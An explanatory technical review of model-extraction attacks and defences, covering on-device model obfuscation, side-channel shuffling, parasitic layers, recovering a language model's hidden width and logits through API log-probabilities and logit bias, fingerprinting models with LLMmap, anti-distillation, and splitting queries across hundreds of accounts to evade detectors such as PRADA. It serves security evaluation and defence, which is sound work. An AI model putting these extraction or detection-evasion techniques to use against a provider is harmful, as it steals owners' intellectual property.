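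1. Renaming replaces each layer's name with a random string, so "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu". Two layers of the same type get different names.
2. Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's compiled code.
3. Structure obfuscation gives false output sizes for the layers, either at random or by making them all as large as the largest.
4. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers.
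5. Extra layer injection adds layers that play no part in the prediction.

The altered library skips the false parts, so customers get the same predictions. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this on ten models with 1,000 random inputs each. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 extra layers, the models took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The 183 MB library grew by between 9 and 126 MB, but the model files shrank, so the total increase was between 3 and 60 MB.

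The researchers tested the tool against three programs that convert models to other formats and one method that reads a model's data directly. Any one of the five disguises stopped all four. A fifth attack, which searches online for a similar public model, was harder to stop. It succeeded on eight of the ten undisguised models. Parameter encapsulation alone reduced this to two, while each of the other four disguises alone left it at eight. With all five disguises together, the attack failed on every model.

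These were existing tools that expect an ordinary file, so their failure to read a disguised one is only weak evidence that an adaptive attacker would fail too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still reverse-engineer the compiled library, though they expect this to take a lot of manual effort. They suggest scrambling the library's code as well.

A determined analyst can probably recover the whole architecture and the weights, because the device needs both to make a prediction. The analyst can run the app in a debugger and follow the numbers from the input to the answer. The false layers do almost no computation, so they barely slow the model down but are easy to spot. Disguising the file leaves the real calculations in place, so it does little to stop an attack like TPUXtract on hardware that leaks. The tool is better at stopping attackers who automatically copy models from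 thousands of apps than an attacker who wants a particular model.

### Hiding memory accesses

Oblivious RAM, a technique from cryptography, hides which addresses a program uses by surrounding each real access with others. The number of accesses needed for each real one grows with the logarithm of the memory size, and is roughly 20 for a memory with a million addresses. Memory access already limits the speed of most neural networks, so oblivious RAM would slow them down a great deal.

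Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava protect only the moments when one layer ends and the next begins. Around each boundary, the processor moves a block of data to new addresses in a secret random order. It uses an "oblivious shuffle", whose reads and writes follow the same pattern whatever the order, so watching the shuffle doesn't reveal the order. The processor also adds dummy accesses so that it reads and writes every address in the block once. Before the model runs, the owner also scrambles the layout of the whole memory once.

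The defence increased memory accesses by an average of 4.5% with blocks of up to 64 addresses and 39% with blocks of up to 512. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the defence and tries every boundary and architecture consistent with the observed accesses. Each doubling of the block size multiplied the number of possible architectures by roughly the same factor. That number was many orders of magnitude higher with all three techniques than with any smaller combination. This is good evidence that the defence works against an adaptive attacker, though the experiments used simulated traces of networks with no more than eight layers.

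The block starts at a random distance before the boundary, and the owner should choose this distance once and keep it. If it changed with every run, an attacker could locate the boundary by comparing the blocks, since they all have to contain it. With blocks that cover 64 steps, about 100 runs would narrow the first boundary down to a step or two. An attacker can combine ranges in the same way when a service switches between two kinds of rounding.

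### Shuffling the order of operations

A processor can multiply a layer's inputs by its weights in any order and get the same result. If it uses a new random order for each run, an attacker who compares the same moment in many traces is comparing operations on different weights. This form of random switching doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

The random order must stay secret, but software can leak it through timing and power use. Programs usually create the order with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random item from those not yet placed. It picks each item by dividing a random number by the number of items left and using the remainder. Many small processors have no division circuit and divide in many steps, so the time and power a division takes depend on the numbers involved.

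Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers to read these numbers from a single trace with 100% accuracy. An attacker who knows the numbers can calculate the shuffled order, restore the original order of operations in each trace and continue as if there had been no shuffling. Software shuffling also roughly doubled the running time on average.

They therefore designed BlackJack, a circuit that shuffles without dividing. It splits the weights into groups, randomly picks a group at each step and takes the next weight from it. Ten weights in two groups can come out in 252 orders, compared with about 3.6 million for a full shuffle. The proposed version, with 16 groups, added 0.56% to the running time, 2.46% to the chip's area and 3.28% to its power use. Ganesan (2024), in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*, describes what appears to be the same design under the name FARO, with overheads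 below 5%.

In a test on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 92.9% accuracy, an attacker who ignored BlackJack's shuffling recovered weights that gave 11.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But BlackJack protects only the weights. The processor still does the same number of multiplications and runs the same activation function, so the attacker can count units and identify the function.

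*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) presents a version of the Fisher-Yates shuffle designed to resist side-channel attacks. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, the chips that TPUXtract attacked.

### How many more traces an attacker needs

Ganesan and colleagues estimate that recovering 64 fully shuffled weights would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces per second. The estimate assumes the attacker must collect a trace for every possible order. An attacker who uses averages needs far fewer traces.

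If shuffling makes a particular multiplication equally likely to happen at any of p moments, its average effect on power use at each moment is 1/p of what it would be without shuffling. Averaging n traces reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so detecting this weaker signal takes about p² times as many traces.

The attacker can do better by adding up the power use at all p moments. The sum always includes the multiplication at full strength, while the noise grows only by a factor of the square root of p, so the attack needs about p times as many traces as it would without a defence. The table gives rough estimates for an attacker who knows the layer's inputs and would need 100 traces without a defence.

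| Defence | Attacker's method | Increase | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical noise ten times as strong | Averages aligned traces | 10² | 10,000 |
| 64 weights in random order | Looks at one moment | 64² | 409,600 |
| 64 weights in random order | Adds up all 64 moments | 64 | 6,400 |
| 64 weights shuffled in leaky software | Recovers the order and realigns | 1 | 100 |

At 1,000 traces per second, collecting even 409,600 would take only about seven minutes. The BlackJack experiments don't contradict this estimate. With 16 weights, the attack needed 30 traces without shuffling. With shuffling, an attack that looks at one moment should need about 7,700, but the researchers stopped at 1,000. Adding up the measurements from all 16 moments should reduce the number needed to about 480, but they didn't try this.

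BlackJack also shuffles the units in a layer, but its groups limit how much this hinders an attack. However large the layer, the first multiplication always comes from one of 16 units and uses one of 16 weights, which gives 256 possibilities. Attacking only this multiplication should take about 6.6 million traces, or just under two hours. That would recover only a few of the weights, and the others would take longer. Shuffling therefore slows an attack, perhaps by enough to matter on a device that runs its model once a minute, but doesn't make it impossible.

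Physical noise could slow a TPUXtract attacker, because the attack has to record thousands of models for every layer. Kurian and colleagues suggest running random extra work on the chip alongside the model, but didn't test this. If the noise forced the attacker to record each of their models 100 times, attacking the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 could take more than ten months instead of three and a half days. The delay would be much smaller for an attacker who can turn off the extra work while recording their own models.

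They also suggest inserting dummy operations between layers at random, or changing the layer order with each run. Dummy operations move a layer's pattern to a different place in the trace without changing its shape. TPUXtract already searches for each pattern by sliding one trace along another, so an adaptive attacker may only need to search further. Comparing several runs would also show which patterns appear every time. Changing the layer order is rarely possible, because most layers take the previous layer's output as input.

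Masking, an older technique, splits each secret number into random parts and calculates with them separately. Averaging the traces of any one part reveals nothing about the number, but an attacker who analyses all the parts together can still recover it. Ganesan and colleagues report that masking made neural-network chips up to 2.8 times slower and up to 5.9 times larger. Masking hides the values but not the number of operations, so it protects weights better than architecture.

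### Adding layers to the network itself

An owner can also insert extra layers that take part in the calculation but barely change the result. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) calls these parasitic layers. They are meant to stop attacks that send queries to a ReLU network and look for kinks in its output. Each parasitic layer adds its own kinks, which the attacker has to separate from the original ones. The method does not address side channels.

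A layer that returns its input exactly (an identity function) could fail to do this. For example, a unit can add 100 to its input, apply ReLU and then subtract 100. This returns every input above −100 unchanged, and the only kink is at −100, where the attacker may never look. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the parasitic layers to return their input plus a fixed amount of random noise, and limit the constants the layers can add. The kinks then can't move out of range. Because the noise is fixed, averaging repeated queries doesn't remove it.

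Chabanne and colleagues inserted such layers into a LeNet trained to read digits. Its accuracy fell from 98.78% to between 98.50% and 98.70%. In a version with batch normalisation, accuracy usually stayed close to the original 99.11%, but fell to 96.64% in the worst case. To check whether the kinks had moved, they created adversarial examples for the original network and tried them on the protected one. Between 12% and 39% no longer worked. This suggests that the network's geometry had changed, but it doesn't show that extraction would fail, because they didn't run an extraction attack.

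Attacks of this kind have since improved. If the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, which infers an architecture from kinks, also works on parasitic layers, it would recover them as part of the architecture. A thief who only wants a working copy could leave them in. To recover the owner's design, the thief could look for layers whose output nearly matches their input, remove them and check whether the copy still works.

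Chabanne and colleagues also suggest inserting different parasitic layers for each query. The answers would then vary slightly, which disrupts the search for kinks as adding noise does. But the false kinks would move from one query to the next while the first layer's own kinks stayed in place, so a patient attacker could tell them apart.

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) try to make the kinks harder to separate without adding layers. They train the units in each layer to have similar weights, so that many of them switch on and off together and the attacker measures a mixture of several units. This doesn't slow the model down, and it changed accuracy by less than 1%. Extracting the weights of unprotected networks took between 14 minutes and four hours, while the protected networks resisted extraction for long periods.

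The units must not become too similar, though. If two of them had identical weights, an attacker could replace both with a single unit in a copy that gives the same answers. The defence also protects only the weights, because it is designed for an attacker who already knows the architecture.

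## Language models behind an interface

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks an entry at random according to those probabilities. Most customers use the model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

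The provider may want to hide the model's hidden width (explained below), version, sampling settings and serving methods such as caching. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, lists architecture and decoding settings among a provider's assets. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this output is useful to a rival mainly as training material.

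As with image classifiers, hiding the design and preventing imitation are separate problems.

### Why the scores reveal the width

Just before a language model picks a token, it has reduced the prompt to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the hidden width, a hyperparameter that tends to grow with model size. The model multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to get a score, called a logit, for each possible token.

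A toy model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a hidden state (a, b) gives the logits (a, b, a + b).

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10) |

The attacker sees only the logits. The logits for prompt C equal those for B plus twice those for A, and the logits for any other prompt are also a combination of those for A and B. The logit vectors have three entries but all lie on a two-dimensional plane, so the width is 2.

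A real model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of a few thousand. The attacker collects logits for more prompts than the width and counts how many of the logit vectors are linearly independent. Because computer arithmetic is slightly inexact, the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the logits vary in each direction. These measurements, called singular values, drop sharply after the last real dimension.

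In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192. Their width estimates were off by at most one for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model in effect uses only 757 dimensions.

The same logits reveal W only up to a change of coordinates. For example, doubling every weight in W and halving every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged.

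### Getting the scores out of a commercial API

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. By combining these two features, customers could recover all the logits.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits. Suppose "the" is the most likely next token and the attacker wants the logit of "zebra". Adding a bias of 10 to the logit of "zebra" brings it into the top five, and the API reports log-probabilities of −2.3 for "the" and −0.3 for "zebra". The logit of "zebra" is 2 above that of "the" with the bias, so it is 8 below without it. One query can measure four tokens this way.

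With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found the widths of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed all five. Ada has a width of 1,024, babbage 2,048 and babbage-002 1,536, and each took $1 or $2 to find. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and the researchers agreed not to publish them. Recovering W cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The researchers estimated that it would cost $2,000 to $8,000 for the GPT-3.5 models but did not try it.

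Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same leak at about the same time (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty outputs would inflate the count and widths are often powers of two. The guess is plausible but not certain, since the width of babbage-002 isn't a power of two.

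They also found an accidental form of random switching. The same query to OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities, possibly because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They sorted the answers by copy using the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which stays the same when the attacker adds a bias to other tokens. The attack still worked, but they estimate that with four copies it needs about 133,000 queries to recover a full set of logits, instead of 25,000.

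### Noise, false dimensions and removed features

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of adding noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage, using the same noise each time a prompt was repeated. More noise made the recovered W less accurate, but it also makes the outputs less useful to customers. Storing a model's weights in fewer bits also introduces imprecision, but the attack found the same width for Llama-7B with 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit weights.

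A rough calculation shows how much noise would hide the width. Suppose the logits typically vary by about 2 and 4,096 dimensions contribute equally, so each contributes about 2/√4096, or 0.03. With n prompts and m tokens, the singular value of one dimension is about 0.03·√(n·m), and the largest singular value produced by independent noise of size s is about s·(√n + √m). For 10,000 prompts and 10,000 tokens, these are about 310 and 200·s, so the noise hides the width only if s is above roughly 1.5. Noise of that size would typically multiply or divide a token's relative probability by nearly five. In a real model, some dimensions contribute much less than others, so weaker noise could hide those and make the model look narrower than it is.

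Carlini and colleagues suggest a more efficient use of noise. The owner adds extra columns to W and fills the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. The new weights are too small to change the predictions noticeably but large enough to make the added dimensions look real. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. As with stored noise, the owner should probably calculate the random numbers from the prompt and a secret key. This is one of the few defences aimed directly at a hyperparameter, and it leaves the attacker with an upper limit on the width.

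OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Providers have several ways to restrict the features involved:

- Refusing queries that use both a bias and log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out its logit from the bias needed. The best version of this takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are available.
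- Replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens stops the attack, and customers can still block words.
- Removing the bias altogether also stops it, but customers lose a tool for controlling the text.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that restricting a model's outputs may not help much after someone has collected enough of them to define the space the logits lie in. Anyone with that data can reconstruct a full set of 100,000 logits from about 4,096 of them until the provider changes the output matrix W.

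Other information may still leak. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines one layer deeper and shows how the shape of the recovered data can reveal a narrow layer that counting dimensions does not detect. Carlini and colleagues also warn that letting customers freely set the temperature and other sampling options could expose the logits again.

### Recovering the sampling settings

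Choosing sampling settings well can be expensive, because people have to read and rate the results. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* gives the example of a company that compares nine configurations by having 20 people each read 100 paragraphs per configuration. At $3.50 a paragraph, this costs $63,000. Stealing the settings cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3.

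The attacker compares the model's own probabilities with how often each token actually appears. The temperature τ changes the ratio between two tokens. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities and q₁ and q₂ are the observed frequencies, then

τ = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

Suppose the model gives "doors" a probability of 0.4 and "eyes" 0.2 at temperature 1, and the attacker sees "doors" 400 times and "eyes" 100 times. The attacker estimates the temperature as ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.04.

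Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so the attacker estimates k by sending the same prompt many times and counting the different tokens that appear. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, then scales those probabilities up to total 1. If a token with a probability of 0.27 before scaling appears 30% of the time, the group's total before scaling was 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. The formula for temperature still works in both cases, because the scaling cancels out of the ratio.

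The attacker needs the model's own probabilities for at least two tokens. Withholding them helps a company that runs a private model, but does little for one that has built a product on a public model, because the attacker can query the public model directly. The researchers ran their own decoding code on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, so they did not attack a real product's hidden settings.

The defence, which randomly replaces some tokens, shifted the attacker's estimates of the temperature and the nucleus setting by 0.1 on average. The attacker could, for example, estimate a temperature of 0.7 as 0.8. An attacker who then tried a few neighbouring values would still have far fewer options to test than the company did.

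### Identifying the model version

Many companies don't say which model their product runs on. An attacker who finds out can look up known weaknesses of that version or, if it is an open model, download it and prepare attacks offline.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. The operator can instruct it to give a false name, and many models give a wrong one even without such an instruction. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, probably because it was trained on text from OpenAI's models. But a wrong answer can still identify a model that gives it consistently.

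LLMmap sends eight questions and feeds the answers to a small classifier. Good questions produce answers that differ between models but stay similar when the same model's settings change. They include "Who created you?", requests that most models refuse in characteristic wording, and sentences that mix languages. The researchers chose the eight from about 50 candidates for how well they worked together.

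The classifier was trained on simulated products with 60 different hidden instructions and a range of temperatures, so it learned to recognise a model despite random sampling. It identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Another form of the tool stores a fingerprint for each model, so an attacker can add new models without retraining it.

How well LLMmap's fingerprints work depends on the task. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used them to match suspect models to their parent models. The correct parent ranked first in only 5 of 22 cases and in the top three in 11.

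### Routing questions between models

LLMmap assumes that a single model answers all eight questions. If a service picks one of three models at random for each question, the chance that all eight answers come from the same one is 1 in 2,187. The classifier would get a mixture unlike anything in its training data and would probably do much worse.

As with the image ensembles, an adaptive attacker could repeat each question until all three models had answered it, which takes about 44 queries on average instead of eight. The attacker could then train a classifier on mixtures of the models' answers. There are 11,480 possible groups of three models from 42, but the attacker could generate the training data by mixing stored answers from single models. If the service keeps the same model for a whole conversation so that the answers stay consistent, the attacker can ask all eight questions in one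 conversation.

Routing questions by difficulty may hide more. LLMmap's questions are short and easy, so a service that sends easy questions to a cheap model might never expose its strongest model. The attacker would need hard questions that also distinguish between models.

### What response times reveal

Response times can also reveal how a model is served. To save computation, many services process requests from several customers together and store results to reuse for prompts that start the same way. A prompt that starts like an earlier one may get a faster answer, so a customer can test for caching by sending a long prompt twice and comparing the times.

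The timing attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe mainly target other customers' prompts, not the provider's design. But Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers.

Random delays would only slow this test down, because an attacker can average them out like other noise. Making every answer take the same time would hide the time saved by the cache, but customers would lose that benefit.

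### Spoiling answers as training material

A rival can copy a language model without knowing its design by training a smaller model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported large campaigns that used many accounts to copy its models' reasoning, tool use and coding.

Some defences change the model's text to make it less useful for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling steers the model towards tokens that should increase the copy's errors, much as the crafted perturbations for image classifiers alter scores to mislead a copy. DOGe retrains the model's final layer for the same purpose, and trace rewriting rewrites each answer before releasing it.

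*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and ten defences. Six of the defences change the answers. Three of these are described above, and the other three, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, plant a signal that should reappear in a copy. The attacker sent 1,000 queries to the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used the answers to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

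They tested these defences against three attacks. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the target's answers. QEDKS does the same but generates its own questions, including follow-ups. SODA trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. The table gives the copy's average percentage accuracy on six tests without a defence, and the change in percentage points with each defence.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
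|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 57.62 | 63.34 | 57.68 |
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.83 | −3.51 | +0.58 |
| DOGe | −1.07 | +0.43 | −0.20 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.34 | −0.78 | −0.59 |
| ADFP | +0.25 | +0.55 | +0.17 |
| GINSEW | −0.17 | +0.51 | +0.01 |
| Radioactivity | −0.07 | +0.69 | −0.30 |

Given the number of test questions, each accuracy figure has a typical random error of about half a point. Only the drop of 3.51 points is clearly larger than that. Antidistillation sampling therefore weakened one attack and had little effect on the other two. Trace rewriting was the only one of the first three defences that lowered accuracy in every case, and each drop was less than a point.

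The defences could still be useful despite these small changes, because the attacks may have transferred little ability to begin with. In a separate test with Llama models, increasing SeqKD's query budget from 100 to 10,000 barely changed the copy's accuracy, which went from 60.7% to 60.5%. Most of that accuracy probably came from the model the attacker started with, so defending the target couldn't have removed it.

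The other four defences in the benchmark screen for suspicious queries or compare finished models. Two of the query detectors flagged all QEDKS traffic but at most 5% of SeqKD traffic, which used questions from a pool of ordinary ones.

Providers can also blur a model's output by withholding its reasoning or showing only a summary. The benchmark offers some indirect evidence of the effect. Model Leeching, an attack that trains only on the final answer extracted from each response, produced a copy with an average accuracy of 61.05%, compared with 61.10% for SeqKD, which uses the full response. On school mathematics problems, however, the Model Leeching copy scored 77.5% and the SeqKD copy 84.8%. Hiding the reasoning may therefore matter most for problems that take several steps, though the two attacks also worded their questions differently.

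### Antidistillation without changing the answers

Diao and colleagues link the random draws across accounts while leaving each account's answers as random as before. The service groups questions by meaning, counts how many each account has asked in each group, and calculates the random seed from the group and the count. If two accounts each ask their third question about the same kind of algebra problem, both get the same seed and probably similar answers. Within one account the count keeps rising, so every answer gets a new seed.

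An honest customer with one account gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities, but a rival with many accounts gets near-duplicates across them. In the simplest case, where all the requests are the same, 50 accounts with 20,000 queries each provide only 20,000 different answers instead of a million. This makes the bound on the copy's error from limited data √50 (about seven) times as large.

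The researchers tested the method with a Qwen3.5 model as the target. The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Copy | Before training | Ordinary answers | Linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
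| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

Linking the answers removed between 19% and 44% of what the copies gained from training. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark result, because the undefended copies had clearly learned a lot. But the test favoured the defence, because the attacker asked each question in ten wordings, so most of the data were repeats that the service could link. An attacker who asked ten times as many different questions would probably lose less of the gain.

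The method also depends on grouping questions correctly. In a test with image generators, the researchers measured how far a copy's pictures were from real ones, with a lower distance meaning a better copy. The distance was 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 with perfect grouping and fully linked noise. When the service grouped 70% of requests correctly and used partly linked noise, the distance was only 9.2. An attacker could make grouping harder by rewording questions, or avoid the links by sending all similar questions through one account.

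This defence does not hide the design. Each account still gets answers with the original probabilities, so an attacker with one account can estimate the temperature or run LLMmap exactly as before.

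## Testing a defence and deciding what to deploy

Several of the defences described so far looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. ModelGuard-W, for example, did well against a naive attacker but gave little protection against one who knew the method. To avoid deploying such a defence, an owner can work through five steps: estimate what the secret is worth, measure how easily an attacker recovers it without a defence, decide how much loss to honest users is acceptable, attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works, and report what the best attack costs. Each step can go wrong in a different way that makes a weak defence look strong.

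### Name the secret and estimate its worth

The owner first writes down exactly what they want to hide, such as λ, the number of layers or the sampling temperature. OWASP's *General controls*, a security guide, lists hyperparameters and experiment documentation among the assets to protect. A value that the service hides well may still appear in a training log.

A hyperparameter is worth roughly what a thief would otherwise spend to find an equally good value. In the earlier examples, that amount ranged from 86 cents for λ on Amazon's platform to $63,000 for a language model's sampling settings.

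Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured in *(A)iSpy* how much tuning hyperparameters improves a model. They gave five language models extra training on various texts, in 19 combinations of model and text. They compared the best hyperparameters from a search with a random choice from the same search grid, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The tuned settings gave lower perplexity in all 19 combinations. The largest gap was for LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia articles, where perplexity was 11.0 with tuned settings and 385.4 with random ones.

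That gap greatly overstates what the secret is worth. The grid's learning rates ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.001, so a random choice could be one no engineer would keep. In 17 of the 19 cases, the random settings left the model worse than before the extra training. LLaMA-2-7B started with a perplexity of 24.6, so a thief who skipped the training would be 13.6 behind the tuned model rather than 374. With OPT-125M, a much smaller model, the thief would be 0.4 behind on web pages.

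A fairer comparison would use published settings or settings found by a search that uses little compute. If those perform nearly as well as the secret ones, a defence protects little of value even if it hides the secret perfectly.

### Measure recovery without the defence

The owner then runs the best available attack on the unprotected model several times and records the error in the attack's estimate of the secret. For λ, the attack could be Wang and Gong's equation, and for an architecture, the metamodel of Oh and colleagues. If the attack fails on the unprotected model, its failure against the defended model doesn't show that the defence works.

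The experiments in Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, show why this step matters. DivQAT protects image classifiers that an owner has compressed for phones by storing their weights in fewer bits. Compressed models often get extra training to adapt to the lower precision, and DivQAT changes what this training minimises to:

error on the true labels − α·D

D measures how much the compressed model's scores differ from the original's, and α sets the weight of this difference. Training therefore favours a model that gives correct labels but different scores from the original, which should mislead a copy trained on them.

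MAZE, one of the attacks in the test, generates its own images. On CIFAR-100, its copy of the undefended model was already wrong 94% of the time, and random guessing is wrong 99% of the time. MAZE's 98% error against DivQAT is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence works.

MAZE also gave erratic results on photographs of house numbers. Its copy had an error of 7% for the original model, 7% after one ordinary kind of compression and 50% after another, although neither kind is a defence. Results from this attack may vary a lot between runs, so the test that gave a 92% error against DivQAT needs repeating before an owner relies on the result.

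### Set the loss honest users can bear

The owner should set this limit before seeing how well the defence works, and measure the loss against the model they would otherwise deploy. Khaled and colleagues report that DivQAT raised the protected model's error by at most 3.7 percentage points over the original, uncompressed model. However, the error was up to 6.1 points higher than that of an ordinary compressed model.

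The table compares ordinary compression with DivQAT. For each, it shows the error, in percent, of the model customers use and of a copy made with KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with public photographs.

| Images | Model, ordinary | Model, DivQAT | Copy, ordinary | Copy, DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
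| Traffic signs | 7.2 | 6.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| House numbers | 5.8 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 21.0 |

On CIFAR-10, DivQAT lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for customers and by only 3.1 points for the thief's copy. It did much better on images of house numbers, where customers lost 3.5 points and the copy lost almost 12. An owner who measured only the copy's error would not see how its loss compares with the customers' loss.

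### Attack with full knowledge of the method

The tester should know everything about the defence except its secret keys and individual random draws. Five attacks cover most of the weaknesses found so far:

1. Repeats. The tester sends the same query many times and averages the answers. A defence can pass falsely if the tester sends each query only once.
2. Near-duplicates. The tester changes the input slightly each time. Stored noise can pass the first test and fail this one.
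3. Label-only training. The tester ignores the scores and trains a copy on the top labels. If this copy is better than the one trained on scores, the damage to the scores was never the attacker's real limit.
4. Identifying the method. The tester sorts the answers by the method or model that produced them, then analyses each group separately. An estimate of λ that lies between two models' true values is a sign that the tester has skipped this.
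5. Learned recovery. The tester applies the defence to their own models and trains a program to undo it, or trains a metamodel on the altered outputs. A metamodel trained only on clean outputs may fail just because the answers look unfamiliar.

For random switching, the tester should run these attacks under each schedule the owner is considering.

### Report the cost of the best attack

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the owner should report the lowest cost at which any attack recovers the secret accurately enough to be useful. In the running example with fresh noise of 0.1, averaging 10,000 answers to x = 1 costs $1 and gives λ to within about 1%. Asking once about x = 1,000 costs a hundredth of a cent and gives λ to within about 0.1%. Until the service refuses large inputs, the owner should therefore report a hundredth of a cent rather than the average of about 50 cents.

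DivQAT's results on house numbers show the same problem. KnockoffNets produced a copy with 21% error. DFME, another attack that generates its own images, produced one with 84% error, and MAZE one with 92%. The 66% average overstates the protection because the most successful attack, KnockoffNets, also used far fewer queries than the others, 50,000 compared with 20 million each.

An estimate of the attacker's effort should include preparation as well as queries, though an attacker can reuse some of the preparation, such as the networks trained for a metamodel, against other targets.

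### Query limits and attackers with many accounts

Noise and switching only delay an attacker who can send unlimited queries. If the noisy service in the running example stops each customer after 100 answers, one customer can estimate λ only to within about 0.1. With 400 accounts, an attacker can collect 40,000 answers and reduce the error to about 0.005. The limit therefore has to cover all the accounts an attacker uses together.

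Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA, a detector that looks at each client separately. PRADA checks whether the distances between a client's queries follow the pattern expected of ordinary use. It needs at least 50 queries from a client to make this check. The attacker sent 2,500 queries to a digit classifier.

The researchers scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of attack queries caught (recall).

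| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients taking turns | none caught | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Pooled, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never tested any of them. By the same calculation, 52 clients would have been enough to avoid testing. Pooling all the queries exposed the attack again, but the attackers could hide it by adding harmless queries. Only 1% of the traffic was then malicious, so the detector's 1% precision and 99% recall mean that it flagged nearly all the traffic.

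The harmless queries came from the attackers, so this result doesn't show how often the detector would flag honest customers. Attackers who hide this way must send 100 times as many queries, but at Amazon's price that raises their bill only from 25 cents to $25.

Real campaigns can use far more accounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, cite Anthropic's report of more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, which a limit of 1,000 queries per account would not have stopped. Making accounts harder to open could help more. RAND, a research organisation, lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users among its controls against model stealing.

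### Monitoring across accounts

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for attacks on language models in the combined traffic of many users. Their detector takes 1,500 queries at a time, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the group with past ordinary traffic using maximum mean discrepancy:

average similarity within the new group + average similarity within the old traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

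If all three averages are 0.4, the result is zero and the new queries look ordinary. If an attacker's queries raise the average similarity within the new group to 0.6 and the other two averages stay at 0.4, the result is 0.2. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing groups of ordinary queries with each other, so they don't need examples of attacks.

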